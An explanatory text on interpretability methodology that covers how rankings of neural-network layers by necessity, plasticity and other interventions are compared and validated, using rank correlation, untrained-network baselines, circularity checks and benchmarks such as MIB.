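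Some differences between rankings are too large to dismiss. On LongBench, which tests understanding of long documents, the plasticity ranking passed in nine of ten transformers and the necessity ranking passed in two. On SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages, plasticity passed in three of the ten and necessity in nine. The models and training budget were the same for both tasks, so testing on only one might lead someone to choose the wrong ranking for the other.

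The counts also vary between experiments on the same model. For Mamba-790m, the plasticity ranking passes on nine of ten tasks in one table, on five of nine in another, and on three of nine with each of two random seeds in a third. These runs differed in their seeds, task lists or metrics. The tables for Qwen3-32B seem to contain a copying error, because they give identical scores for two different sets of top layers on six of the ten tasks. These tables shouldn't count as evidence for either ranking.

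### Comparing two rankings

Researchers usually compare two complete rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. It replaces each score with its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks. If there are no ties, this gives

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a layer's two ranks and n is the number of layers. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no overall tendency either way.

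In the three-block example, necessity ranks the blocks 1, 2, 3 and Block Influence ranks them 2, 1, 3. The squared rank differences d² sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. This value means little with only three blocks, since two unrelated rankings would be identical one time in six.

Tied scores should share the average of their ranks. Blocks 1 and 3 have a direct contribution of zero, so they tie behind block 2 and each get rank 2.5. The correlation with necessity, ρ, is then 0. If a program breaks the tie arbitrarily, ρ becomes 0.5 or −0.5. When every layer ties, as in whole-state patching at a single position, ρ is undefined.

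An ordinary correlation can depend almost entirely on one very large score. Rank correlation (ρ) avoids this, but agreement on the top layer still has some influence. If two methods rank the same layer highest and order the others in unrelated ways, ρ is 3/(n + 1) on average, or 0.23 for 12 layers and 0.09 for 32. Computing ρ with and without the first layer is a useful check, and Abbes and colleagues did this for necessity and plasticity. In Qwen3-1.7B, the first layer had 94% of the total necessity, and leaving it out changed ρ only from −0.47 to −0.40.

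This also means the other 27 layers shared just 6% of the total. When scores are that close, small measurement errors can reorder the layers, which moves ρ towards zero. A simple check is to rank the layers separately on two halves of the inputs. If each method's two rankings correlate at only 0.5, two methods that measure exactly the same thing will also correlate at about 0.5. A value near zero, like those Abbes and colleagues found for their largest transformers, can therefore come from nearly equal or noisy scores as well as from a real lack of relationship.

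If someone plans to use only the top few layers, the overlap between the two rankings' top sets may be more relevant than ρ. Two random sets of six layers out of 32 share 1.1 layers on average, or 19% of a set. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, necessity and plasticity had a ρ of −0.30, yet their top sets overlapped by 27%, slightly more than chance.

### Untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that apparently responded to the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar exercise on BERT with random weights. Before any correction, several components of its layers' activations correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive, although the network had learned nothing.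 A standard correction for multiple tests should remove these results.

Other false findings survive such a correction. In the next experiment, probes predicted sentiment from every layer of the trained BERT much more accurately than chance. But when the researchers compared the trained model to 100 copies with random weights, none of its layers was reliably better. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were reliably better. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the words, and it survives a pass through random layers.

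What to randomise depends on the question. In an experiment on Pythia-160M, the researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the blocks. Probes for the latitude and longitude of named places explained about 45% of the variation when applied to the embeddings, and 38% when applied after the last random block. Probes on the trained model's final layers did reliably better than those on the random blocks, so the trained blocks had learned something about location. A comparison with guessing would also have credited the blocks with information already in the embeddings. One could also randomise a single block to test its learned weights, or shuffle the labels to see how well a probe can fit random labels.

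The equivalent check for a ranking of layers is to apply the same method to several untrained copies of the network. If they give nearly the same order as the trained network, the ranking probably reflects the architecture rather than anything the network learned. Block Influence is an obvious method to check this way, since Men and colleagues derived its tendency to fall with depth from transformers with random weights. For patching, raw changes in margin are a better comparison than recovery ratios, because an untrained network may hardly distinguish the two inputs, which makes the ratio unreliable.

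### Circular tests and shared assumptions

Suppose someone ranks layers by skipping them, then confirms the ranking by skipping the highest-ranked layers on new inputs. This shows that the scores are stable, but not that skipping is a good way to find the layers a decision depends on, because any flaw in the method also affects the test. For example, a first layer that every task needs would pass the test each time.

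A different intervention can rule out explanations that the original one can't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of an OR gate in which parts A and B each copy the same input, which is on or off. The network works with either part alone, so removing one part at a time can't distinguish an explanation based on A from one based on B. But forcing A on while the input is off turns the output on, which rules out the explanation based on B alone, and forcing B on likewise rules out the one based on A alone.

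Agreement between methods is weak evidence for a similar reason. In the three-block example, re-initialising, skipping, patching and gradients all give block 3 a score of zero. Each method assesses one block at a time while the others work normally, so none of them detects how block 3 compensates for block 2. Since gradient estimates approximate patching, agreement between the two mostly shows that the approximation is accurate.

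### Networks with a known mechanism

One way to avoid circularity is to use a network whose mechanism is known in advance. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights. InterpBench contains small transformers trained to follow a specified mechanism, so their weights are more like those of ordinary models than Tracr's are.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with tests on ordinary models. It scores methods for finding circuits, the sets of connections between components that perform a task. The researchers trained a network with a known circuit for choosing the correct one of two names, and measured how well each method ranked the connections in that circuit above the others (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance).

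In GPT-2 small, where the true circuit isn't known for certain, they kept only the highest-scoring connections and replaced the rest with activations from another prompt, repeating this for circuits of many sizes. The error in the last column is the average distance between 100% and the share of the margin that survived, so lower is better.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | Error, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
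| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate, replacing with another input's value | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Gradient estimate, replacing with the mean | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The two simple gradient estimates show the circularity. In GPT-2 small, the estimate based on replacing activations with another input's values looks far better than the one based on replacing them with the mean. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the test also replaces activations with another input's values. When the estimates are compared with the known circuit instead, the one based on the mean does slightly better. That gap is too small to mean much, since even random scores, which should be at chance, came out 0.06 below it.

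Patching each connection has the lowest error in GPT-2 small but does worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that the method doesn't account for how connections work together. Using too few examples should push the score towards 0.5, but the score is 0.28, so the number of examples can't be the whole explanation. The two columns also come from different networks, and some methods may suit one network better than the other.

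Across the ordinary models and tasks, a version of integrated gradients performed best on average. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a community competition based on the benchmark, whose leaderboard remains open to new methods. Part of each test set is private. For the name task, the private part contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

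These results apply only indirectly to whole layers. A circuit may include only one head from a layer, and if it includes components from most layers, knowing the circuit doesn't tell you how to rank them. Methods that selected whole components instead of connections generally had higher errors, probably because each component brings in many unnecessary connections. Selecting a whole layer would bring in even more of them.

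Another part of MIB does compare layers, by testing whether each layer's activations contain a particular intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If they do, replacing the part that represents the carry with its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best method produced the predicted answer in 65% of cases at the best layer and 54% on average across layers. Choosing the highest-scoring of many layers somewhat overstates that layer's accuracy, so a fair test would choose the layer on one set of sums and score it on another.

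A network can have more than one correct ranking of its layers, even when its mechanism is fully known. In the three-block example, every coefficient is known, yet block 1 ranks first by necessity and block 2 ranks first by direct contribution. Both rankings describe the network correctly, so a benchmark for layers would also have to specify which intervention's effects the ranking should predict.
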